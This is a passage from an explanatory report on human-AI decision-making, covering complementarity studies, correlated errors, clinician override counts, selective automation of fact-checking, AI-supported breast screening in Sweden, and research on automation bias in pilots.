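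Ten of the 74 studies gave people feedback by telling them the correct answers. Their average g was 0.12, compared with −0.17 for the others. Neither figure differs clearly from zero, and the interval for the difference between them just includes zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its output, with a g of 0.3 with feedback and −0.31 without it. This makes sense if an explanation mainly makes an answer more convincing, whether right or wrong, until people learn which explanations tend to come with mistakes. It could also be why explanations seemed to make no difference in the original review, which averaged studies with and without feedback.

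This idea is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. The figure of 0.3 comes from 24 comparisons, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experimenters gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the results may have been better in the studies with feedback for another reason. Berger and colleagues tried to allow for this by adding each feature recorded in the original review to their analysis, one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. They also had case-by-case data from three studies, in which participants learned to follow a better AI more closely when they had useful information to learn from.

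Berger and colleagues add that people learn little when feedback is late or noisy, as it is in many jobs. Unlike a support agent, a loan officer may wait years to learn of a mistake, and never finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

### An inventory game in which the pair won

One recent experiment did find synergy, in a task with plenty of feedback. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 participants in a classroom play a game based on sales data from the clothing retailer H&M. In each period, players decided how much stock to order, then saw what sold. They lost sales if they ordered too little and paid for storage if they ordered too much. Each player's score was their profit as a share of what they would have earned by meeting all demand with nothing left over.

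Each participant played three products, one under each of three arrangements, with products and arrangements combined at random. Participants always received the recommendation of a standard ordering formula. In the first arrangement, they decided with only that recommendation. In the second, they also saw a language model's recommendation and reasons before deciding. In the third, the model decided, and participants could send it advice every four periods. The researchers also ran the formula and the model without any person.

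| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model using the formula | 0.482 |
| Person using the formula | 0.466 |
| Person using the formula and the language model | 0.534 |
| Language model decides, person sends advice | 0.464 |

People who saw the model's recommendation and placed the orders themselves did better than both the model alone and people working without it. Their gain was about 10% over whichever of those two did better on each product. When people only advised the model and it placed the orders, the results were no better than the model's alone.

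The players' orders show what they contributed. For one product, some shipments never arrived. The formula kept counting them as in transit, so it ordered too little, and the model did not always correct for this. Players noticed the problem and ordered more. They also ordered less than the model recommended for a blazer in summer and more as autumn approached, and they reacted to sudden jumps in demand. The model could also do all of this, and often did. Baek and colleagues conclude that people and the model were using the same sort of reasoning but lapsed at different times.

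An average gain like this can arise without anybody beating both their own unaided score and the AI's. Suppose the AI scores 50, half the players score 40 alone and half score 60, so the players also average 50. If the weak players copy the AI and the strong ones ignore it, the average rises to 55, a 10% gain, although nobody has beaten both scores. Baek and colleagues tested for this and found that the average individual gain was clearly positive for only one of the three products.

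The researchers could not observe the same person playing the same product with and without the model, so they compared the groups. They first raised any score in the group without the model that was below the model's own score to match it. Suppose 80% of that group then scores 0.5 or less, compared with 20% of the group with the model. The model's help must then have moved at least 60% of people from 0.5 or less to above 0.5. By this method, at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the product, beat both their unaided score and the model's. The lowest of these estimates is uncertain and could be as little as 12%.

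The result therefore holds for many individuals as well as for the average. But it comes from a classroom experiment with three products and a language model that a current one would probably beat, and a better model would be harder to improve on. The "person alone" also had the formula's advice, which probably made the test of synergy stricter, since people without any help would presumably have done worse.

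### Mistakes in common

Synergy depends on people and the model lapsing at different moments, as Baek and colleagues found they did. Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions, each with 80% accuracy. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cases (20% of 20%). Someone who always knew which judge to believe would then be right in 96% of cases, compared with a ceiling of 94% in the loan example.

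Mistakes usually overlap more than that. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the general formula. If the two judges' error rates are *e₁* and *e₂*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then

*chance that both are wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).*

Two judges who are each right 80% of the time are both wrong with probability 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*. A correlation of 0.5 makes both wrong in 12% of cases, which lowers the pair's maximum accuracy to 88%. It also halves the number of disagreements, the only cases where a second judge can help. The last column of the table gives the share of disagreements that someone would have to settle correctly for the pair to reach 84%.

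| Error correlation | Both wrong | Disagree | Ceiling | Disagreements to settle correctly for 84% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 96% | 63% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 24% | 92% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 88% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 8% | 84% | 100% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% | Impossible |

Settling the disagreements by tossing a coin always gives 80%, whatever the correlation.

Correlated mistakes reduce the value of the weaker partner's judgment most. If the loan officer (70% accurate) and the AI (80% accurate) make independent mistakes, they disagree in 38 of every hundred cases, and the officer is right in 14 of those, or 37%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, they disagree in only about 20 cases, and the officer is right in about 5 of them, or one in four. The officer then needs a very good reason to insist when the AI disagrees.

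Agreement between a person and an AI is also weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. If two judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they are right in 94% of the cases where they agree. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 86%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses people who overlook this correlation, an error it calls correlation neglect. They treat the AI's answer as separate evidence, so they count any information they share with it twice. With these figures, a doctor who assumes independence and stops investigating when the AI agrees would be wrong more than twice as often as she expects.

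In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found that the errors of people and language models on real forecasting and social-science questions were positively correlated. Asking the model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

Byun and Wilder also considered people who do not know how good the AI is, as is common with a new tool or a new use for it. If the AI's errors tend to go in the opposite direction to the person's, giving the AI's prediction a little weight is guaranteed to help, as long as the prediction has some minimum relation to the truth. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee holds only when the AI is good enough and the person's own judgement poor enough to make up for it. Byun and Wilder regard the second case as a move towards automation, because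 the main reason to use the AI is then the person's poor judgement. A person who knew exactly how the two sets of errors were related could gain from any AI that added something new.

Guo and colleagues go further and propose a threshold for the correlation, above which no method of combining answers and confidence levels can beat the better partner. As a rule of thumb, they put the threshold at roughly the partners' accuracy, so two judges who are each 80% accurate could gain only if their correlation were below 0.8. But a footnote restricts the formula for the threshold to accuracy close to chance, which is 50% for a yes-or-no question. At 80% the formula gives a threshold of 3.2, and no correlation can exceed 1. Their data fit the general idea. Among 4,000 pairings of people with image-recognition models, those below the threshold gained 4.2 points on average and those above it gained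 almost nothing. Even so, an organisation should not use the threshold to decide whether a pairing is worth trying.

### Who prevails when they disagree

The ceiling only shows what a perfect arbitrator could achieve, and in practice the arbitrator is usually the person. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out how good that person has to be. Suppose that when the person and the AI agree, their shared answer stands, and that when they disagree, the final answer follows one of them. The pair's result can then differ from the AI's only where the person overrides it. Counting everything as a share of all cases,

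*accuracy together = accuracy of the AI + right overrides − wrong overrides.*

The pair therefore beats the AI only if more overrides are right than wrong, as with Meehl's broken leg. The same reasoning applies to cases where the person gives up their own answer for the AI's:

*accuracy together = accuracy of the person + right acceptances − wrong acceptances.*

A person and an AI achieve synergy when together they outperform the stronger of the two working alone. When the AI is stronger, this depends on whether the person improves on the AI's answers when overriding them. When the person is stronger, it depends on whether the AI's suggestions are better than the person's own answers in the cases where the person accepts them.

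Campagner and his co-authors tested this on seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, then gave a final answer.

| Study | Clinician alone | AI alone | Together | Overrides, right / wrong | Acceptances, right / wrong | Synergy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 | No |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 | No |
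| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 | No |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 | No |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 | Yes |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 | Yes |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 | Yes |

In the knee study, the AI was right in 1,242 of 1,548 decisions. The radiologists added 202 correct answers by rightly overriding it and removed 238 by wrongly overriding it. They also sometimes dropped an answer on which they and the AI had agreed, which the simple equation ignores, and this removed another 10 correct answers. That left 1,196 correct decisions, or 77%. In the colorectal study, the endoscopists were the stronger partner, so the relevant figures are the 827 times they rightly accepted the AI's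 answer and the 540 times they wrongly accepted it.

Clinicians using AI did better than either clinicians or AI alone in three of the seven studies. In those three, the clinicians alone were at least slightly better than the AI, while in the other four the AI was better, which is consistent with the 2024 review. Campagner and his co-authors use the term "dominance trap" for cases where the AI is much better than the clinicians and the clinicians fail to catch its errors. They suspect that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

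Their own counts suggest a different cause, which is under-reliance on the AI. The radiologists in the knee study kept their original diagnosis in 440 of their 507 disagreements with the AI, which is not what discouraged people do. When they had been right and the AI wrong, they kept their diagnosis 202 times out of 223. Most of their errors in these disagreements came from keeping a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right, which they did 238 times out of 284. The pattern was milder in the other three failures, where clinicians kept a correct diagnosis against wrong advice about 85% of the time and rejected correct advice about 60% to 65% of the time. Having to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may have encouraged this under-reliance.

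Accepting the AI's advice more often would have brought these clinicians closer to the AI's performance, but not past it. To beat the AI, they also had to tell its mistakes from its correct answers. They had plenty of room to improve, because the correlation between the radiologists' errors and the AI's, calculated from the counts, was only about 0.04. If they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it, they would have reached 95% instead of 77%. In the X-ray study the correlation was also close to zero, and the pair reached 88%. In the colorectal study it was about 0.36, so the pair could have reached at most 87%, but it still beat both the clinicians and the AI alone.

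Researchers simulated the AI in five of the seven studies, so its mistakes may not resemble those of a real product. The two real systems, for X-rays and colorectal lesions, both produced synergy. The X-ray study had the largest gain but only seven orthopaedic specialists. In the ulcerative colitis study, more than half of the small gain over clinicians working alone came from cases where they changed an answer the AI had supported. The clinicians might have made some of those corrections without AI if they had looked at the images a second time.

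### No rule that always works

A fixed rule, such as always following whichever partner is more confident, could replace human judgement in settling disagreements between a person and an AI. This works when confidence is a good guide to who is right in a disagreement. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that confidence may not be a good guide even when both partners are calibrated, meaning that when either gives an event a probability of 80%, it happens 80% of the time.

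Here is an invented example with 100 loan applicants.

| Applicants | Officer's estimated chance of default | AI's estimated chance of default | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 80% | All defaulted |
| 15 | 80% | 40% | None defaulted |
| 15 | 40% | 80% | None defaulted |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | All defaulted |

The officer gives 75 applicants an 80% chance of default, and 60 of them (80%) do default. Of the 25 given a 40% chance, 10 (40%) default. The officer is therefore calibrated, and by symmetry so is the AI. If each predicts a default whenever the chance is above one half, each is wrong about 25 applicants and so 75% accurate. They disagree about 30 applicants, none of whom defaults, and in each case the more confident partner is the one predicting a default. Following the more confident partner gives 40 mistakes and 60% accuracy, worse than either alone. Averaging the estimates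 gives the same result, because the average of 80% and 40% is still above one half.

Following the less confident partner would score 90% here but would do badly elsewhere. Peng and colleagues prove that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a decision has this problem. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same partner, it will do worse than the less accurate of the two in at least one situation. Synergy is still possible under this theorem, and need not be rare.

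Peng and colleagues identify one exception, which is that following a calibrated partner is always safe when that partner is completely certain. A bank could therefore let the AI decide and have the officer step in only for obvious errors, much like Meehl's broken leg, or reverse the roles. Being 95% sure is not enough, because a partner who is right 95% of the time overall may be right far less often when the other disagrees.

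A rule can also do better if the person's and the AI's errors are independent, but nobody can ensure that they are. It is more practical to learn from past cases that both have answered and whose outcomes are known. A person who looks at the case itself has an advantage over any rule in the theorem, because those rules use only the two probabilities. For example, an endoscopist can see the lesion, and a player in the inventory game could see that a shipment had not arrived.

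Many employers don't record what their staff decide before seeing the AI's answer. Researchers could count the right and wrong overrides in the clinical studies only because the clinicians wrote down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. A hospital that shows its doctors the AI's answer from the start can compare their final decisions with the AI's, but it cannot tell how often the AI corrected them and how often it led them to abandon a correct diagnosis.

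## When is it better to let the AI decide alone?

The simplest argument for replacement is that if people override the AI wrongly more often than rightly, an organisation gets better decisions by not letting them override it. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where several trials have compared doctors alone, doctors with a language model, and the model alone.

### Doctors who had the AI but scored below it

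Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. For each case, the doctors listed possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and the tests they would order next. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the usual sources. Graders who did not know each doctor's group gave median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined, had a median score of 92%. After statistical adjustment, it scored 16 points above the doctors without it (confidence interval 2 to 30).

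The trial took place in late 2023 and was small. GPT-4 did only six cases, three times each, and *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* points out that the confidence interval for the doctors' result allows for either some benefit or some harm. The trial also did not show why the doctors gained so little, though they may have used the chatbot badly. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots for clinical decision-making* examined chat logs from two randomised trials. Some doctors pasted in the whole case, some pasted parts of it, some wrote a summary, and some typed short queries as if into a search engine. None of these approaches was associated with higher scores, so giving the model too little information is unlikely to be the main explanation.

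In later trials doctors did gain from AI. In one, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI collaborative workflows*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians either start from the AI's opinion or see it after forming their own. Accuracy was 85% when clinicians saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, against 75% with traditional resources. But according to *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises both trials, doctors with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone in either.

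The gap also appears among specialists. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors working in dermatology answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the doctors would have scored about five percentage points higher by copying every answer. The AI ran on Llama-4 Scout, which was not a leading model. GPT-5, without access to reference documents, correctly answered 92.7% of 2,207 questions from the same collection.

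These were exam-style questions, and a doctor's real work is messier. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) used cases in which a general doctor had written to a specialist for advice, with the gaps and distractions that such messages contain. In a randomised study later added to the paper, 101 general doctors wrote management plans with conventional resources, with GPT-5.4, or with any tool they liked. AI improved the plans, but the doctors who had it still scored below many AI systems working alone. On average they exchanged fewer than two messages with the model per case, and they often left out its good recommendations.

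Wu and colleagues also found that if the doctors had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 made to their own plans, they would have outscored both their actual plans and the model as they had used it. This counts against replacement, because it means the doctors knew things that the model had missed. The scoring may also exaggerate the doctors' weakness, because it penalised a plan for every important step missing from it. Many of the missing steps concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor may do without writing them down.

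Some doctors already think that AI alone will probably soon do better than doctors, or than doctors supervising AI, at five basic cognitive tasks of medicine. Emanuel and co-authors call this prospect "unsettling" in an August 2026 *JAMA* article, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. They expect AI to work autonomously in some clinical settings by 2030. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists information gathering, diagnosis, choosing tests with cost in mind, recommending treatment and managing chronic illness among the tasks where language models reportedly do better.

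A common objection to these results is that they come from artificial tests. *Beyond autonomy* notes that AMIE, a Google DeepMind system that beat primary care doctors on 30 of 32 criteria for a diagnostic conversation, did so in text only, with unlimited time, no real patients and no responsibility for anyone. The criticism is fair, but it applies to the doctors' scores too, since they worked on the same cases. It justifies testing AI alone on real patients, but it doesn't show that supervision by a doctor would improve the results.

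### A rule for deciding which cases to automate

Giving every case to the AI, or every case to a person, ignores that an AI is more reliable on some cases than on others. If the AI is calibrated, its probabilities indicate which ones. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) shows how to use those probabilities to divide the cases.

Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true. The AI gives a probability *x* that it is. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when *x* is above one half and "false" when it is below, so it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Now suppose a person sees *x*, looks into the statement and decides. Agarwal and colleagues write *V(x)* for the chance that this person is right. The rule is then

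*let the AI decide if V(x) < max(x, 1 − x), and otherwise let the person decide.*

When the AI gives a probability of 0.9, a person is worth asking only if people who see that figure are right more than 90% of the time. At 0.5, they only need to be right more than half the time.

Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would never do worse than max(*x*, 1 − *x*), because they could always copy the AI. Every gain from automation under this rule therefore comes from people using the AI's advice badly. An employer does not need to know whether the cause is pride, haste or distrust, since *V(x)* already includes the effect of all three.

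The rule makes one substantial assumption, that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on how the AI words the message or which other cases it has already taken. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by estimating *V(x)* in one experiment and using it to predict the results of another.

### The fact-checking experiment

In a July 2024 experiment, 1,501 people recruited online, roughly representative of American adults, each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. They saw the probability GPT-4o assigned to each statement, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. Unlike participants in most of the experiments in the 2024 review, they also learned the right answer every time.

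| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the probability is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | AI |

People did better than the AI when it gave a probability between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range. The differences were large in both directions but nearly cancelled out, so people were right 73.5% of the time overall, compared with the 73.3% they would have reached by copying the AI.

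In September the economists recruited new participants and compared several arrangements. In one, called selective automation, the AI judged the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every case without advice | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide every case with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
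| AI decides every case | 73.3% | None |
| Selective automation, no advice on the remaining cases | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Selective automation, advice on the remaining cases | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

(The times are averages over all statements, including those that nobody looked at.)

Selective automation did better than having either the AI or people decide every case, and it took less than half the human time of the arrangements in which people decided them all. Giving people the AI's advice on the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. This makes sense, because a person learns little from an AI that reports a probability near one half. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases well rather than from people and the AI working on the same case.

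The predictions from the first experiment were within 1.6 points of the results for every arrangement, though accuracy without advice was a little higher than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think the statements that were easy for the AI were also slightly easier for people. Their assumption was therefore not exactly true, but it was close enough to choose the right arrangement.

Participants under-used the AI mainly because they trusted themselves too much. When they reported being certain that a statement was true, it was false 16% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's tendency to give the AI's information too little weight would have added only 0.1. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated certainly true than on one it rated 0.5, but this reduced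 effort did little damage to the quality of their judgement.

The participants were members of the public, not professional fact-checkers, so the figures 0.33 and 0.69 don't apply to a hospital. Experts know more, so their *V(x)* would probably be higher and they should decide a wider range of cases themselves. They may also make mistakes for different reasons. An earlier study led by Agarwal found that radiologists judged their own information about correctly but gave the AI's too little weight. The method is easier to transfer than the figures, because an organisation that shows its staff the AI's probabilities and later learns the right answers can estimate *V(x)* from its own records.

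### What a better AI does to the division of work

GPT-4o was a leading model in 2024. The economists reran the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, and gave it web access. Sol classified 86.4% of the statements correctly on its own. They estimate that selective automation would reach 86.7%, while people who decided every case after seeing Sol's probabilities would reach 83.0%.

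Sol would still pass 139 of every thousand statements to people, but mostly ones near the edge of the range, where a person is only slightly more likely than Sol to be right. Checking them at 45 seconds each would take an hour and three quarters and prevent three or four mistakes. Some publishers would pay for this, but few would pay to have people decide all thousand, which would take over twelve hours and produce about 34 more mistakes than Sol alone.

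The estimate has two weaknesses. No participant saw Sol's probabilities, so the calculation assumes that people would respond to them as they did to GPT-4o's. Some of the answers treated as correct are also wrong. The economists inspected 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database, and in 12 the database was wrong or ambiguous. If that share is typical, Sol's true error rate is closer to 5% than to 14%, and some of the advantage the calculation gives people may come from agreeing with mistaken labels.

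The case for fully automating the checking of simple factual statements is now strong. Humans still contribute, but their contribution has become too small for this experiment to measure with any confidence.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Fact-checking is an unusually easy case for the rule because the two possible mistakes are equally bad, which is not true of cancer screening. Suppose an AI gives a woman a 10% chance of having cancer. A rule based on accuracy would send her home, because "no cancer" would be right nine times out of ten. But if missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary further examination, the expected harm is 0.10 × 50 = 5 from sending her home and 0.90 × 1 = 0.9 from calling her back. On those figures, the AI should call back anyone whose chance is above about 2%. Agarwal and colleagues note that their approach works for goals other than accuracy,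 as long as somebody can measure them.

In the best trial of AI in breast screening, the AI did not decide alone. Between April 2021 and December 2022, four sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each set of mammograms, which is the usual practice in Europe. In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations received each score (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

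| Risk score | Who read the examination | What the AI showed them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One radiologist | The score |
| 8 or 9 | One radiologist | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two radiologists | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |

The radiologists had instructions to read each examination before turning on the AI's marks, and to call back the 1% of women with the highest risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They decided whether to call each woman back, and could take a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues. The only decision the AI made alone was how many radiologists would read each examination. This still replaced some of the radiologists' work, since it removed the second reader for about nine women in ten.

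| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In a trial of AI-supported mammography screening, radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, and they found 29% more cancers with practically the same rate of false alarms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's figures for cancers diagnosed between screenings, which matter because they include the ones that screening missed. The trial met its goal of showing that AI would not increase these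 "interval cancers" by more than a fifth. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not establish that AI reduces them.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation. Adding the cancers found at screening to those diagnosed in between gives about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. Some of the difference may be chance. The rest would be cancers that, without AI, would have been found more than two years later or never. Patients benefit from early detection of cancers that would have been found later, but are harmed needlessly by treatment for those that would never have been found. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, with no increase in the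 least dangerous type of early growth. This suggests earlier detection, but only further rounds of screening can show whether that is the explanation.

The trial had no group in which AI decided alone, so it is not evidence for or against full replacement. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another study, ScreenTrustCAD, which did make that comparison. AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (interval 0.93 to 1.04), and AI with one radiologist found 1.04 times as many (1.00 to 1.09), so the radiologist seems to have added a little. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* pooled studies in which AI sorted the examinations, and in some of these studies radiologists could skip the low-risk ones. Detection stayed the same (ratio 1.02) and 11% fewer women were called back. Each study had set its threshold to preserve detection,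 so the steady result is less impressive than it sounds.

Science Media Centre Spain (2026) quotes an outside radiologist, Ignacio Miranda Gómez, on the limits of the Swedish trial. It covered one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. He sees the trial as a reason to reorganise radiologists' work, not to remove them. That is reasonable, because a radiologist decided every woman's result in the trial. But a clinic that uses one reader instead of two for low-risk examinations will want to know what the remaining reader adds, and the trial cannot show that.

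### Reasons to keep people anyway

Organisations care about more than accuracy on past cases. There are five common arguments for keeping people involved, and better AI affects some more than others.

To apply the rule, an organisation must know how often people and the AI are right, and many, like the bank with its rejected applicants, never fully find out. Better AI does not solve this, because it cannot supply an outcome that nobody observed. Nor is this a reason to prefer experts, because an organisation that cannot measure the AI's mistakes cannot measure theirs either. Organisations can partly remedy the problem by continuing to send a small random share of the automated cases to people, and banks can lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the AI would have turned down. No audit will help with effects that nobody records, such as whether a patient felt able to mention a second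 problem.

Conditions also change. Agarwal and colleagues say that an organisation can recalibrate an AI's probabilities as the mix of cases drifts, but this works only if the change is slow and fresh outcomes keep coming in. After a sudden change, the AI may be wrong but just as confident. Even small differences can matter. Every model performed worse when Wu and colleagues altered details of their medical cases that should not have affected the advice. Changing conditions become a weaker reason to keep human experts as AI improves, because a more capable model is more likely to detect that something is odd, as the language model in the inventory game often did. However capable the AI is, experts are still needed when the software breaks down. In Sweden the software failed to process 342 examinations, and two radiologists read them in the ordinary way, which would have been impossible in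 a clinic that had dismissed its radiologists.

Rare, severe errors are harder to rule out than ordinary ones. If an AI makes no severe error in *n* cases, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes some 30,000 cases without a severe error, and few organisations run trials that large before they buy. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, following a system's advice directly risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, while doing nothing risked it in 37%. More than four fifths of the severe errors were omissions, which a tired reader is unlikely to spot. Even the worst of these systems might be an improvement for a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, but it would not be for a patient who can see a good specialist today.

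Better AI weakens this argument too, but it also makes the remaining errors harder to study. Suppose an AI makes one severe error in every thousand cases and a reviewer catches half of them. The reviewer then prevents one severe error per 2,000 cases, and does net harm if they introduce two of their own over the same cases. Reviewers may catch fewer than half. AI can also review work, and Wu and colleagues found that having one strong model review the work of other models reduced errors, particularly when the models came from different companies.

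Somebody must be responsible for an AI's decisions however accurate it is, because a patient injured by a wrong one will want compensation. Emanuel and co-authors acknowledge that payment systems have no category for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability law assume a supervising human. These rules are obstacles to replacing clinicians today, but governments and insurers can change them. A hospital could take on liability for its AI's decisions much as it does for its laboratory equipment. Responsibility is therefore a good reason to have a named person or company answer for the outcome, but a weaker reason to have somebody decide each case, since a doctor who signs off 200 AI decisions an hour takes the blame without having any real control.

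Finally, people may have a right to a human decision, or simply want one. European data protection law lets people object, with exceptions, to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Someone who believes that a judge should look a defendant in the eye before passing sentence will not be persuaded by more accurate software. For cases where a person must decide everything, Agarwal and colleagues find that the best arrangement is to show that person the AI's probability.

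But the right to a human decision reduces accuracy more as AI gets better. The economists estimate that requiring a person to decide every case lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points with GPT-4o and would lower it by 3.7 points with GPT-5.6 Sol. The requirement may also harm other people, such as patients who wait longer because a doctor must approve every routine result. An organisation can reduce these problems by letting the AI decide first and giving anyone who asks a fresh decision by a person with the time and authority to reach a different one. Any loss of accuracy or time is then limited to cases where somebody asks, although people who do not know they can ask will get little from the right.

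## Why do experts accept wrong advice from AI?

Leaving a person in charge of a decision helps only if that person notices when the AI is wrong, and experts often do not. Psychologists began to study why in the 1990s, when airlines were handing more monitoring work to cockpit computers. They described two kinds of mistake, which still account for most of what goes wrong when doctors use chatbots.

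### Omission and commission

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots on simulated flights in a "glass cockpit", where computer screens replace most of the dials. They described automation bias as a mental shortcut that leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked. A commission error is doing what the machine wrongly says, either without checking other information or despite information that contradicts it, as when a radiologist calls back a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow.

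In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka compared people with and without an automated aid to find out whether the aid causes these errors. Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half had an aid that announced these events. It missed 6 of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

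| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events handled correctly, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |
| Events missed, out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |

The aid improved the students' overall performance but made them much worse on the events where it failed. They missed 41% of the events it did not announce, compared with 3% for students who had no aid and therefore kept watching. They also followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, although a quick look at the gauges would have shown that they were wrong. Following the aid every time would have scored 88, so the students added almost nothing to its performance.

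People can follow a machine's wrong advice even when they underestimate its accuracy. On average, participants guessed that the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

### Did they look at the gauges?

A person can make a commission error by never looking at the evidence against the machine, or by looking at it and believing the machine anyway. Skitka tried to separate these two causes with a written scenario in which 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine plane. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, the gauges showed engine 2 failing, and the students had to shut one down. They made this choice 18 times, with different figures for the reliability of the computer and the gauges, and for the distance to the nearest airport.

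On average the students favoured neither source and mostly went with whichever was more reliable. Different students, given a scenario about an overheating car, showed the same average. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they do not check, rather than because they check and dismiss what they find. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since students reading about a fire have more time than a pilot. The average also hid some students who leaned towards the computer and others who leaned towards the gauges.

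Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the cockpit research and related work in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), and linked both kinds of error to attention. People monitor a machine badly mainly when another task competes for their attention, as the joystick did in Skitka's simulator. They can also look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem among experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Mosier and colleagues' pilots even tended to remember expected cues that had never appeared, so a false message may affect what people think they saw as well as where they look.

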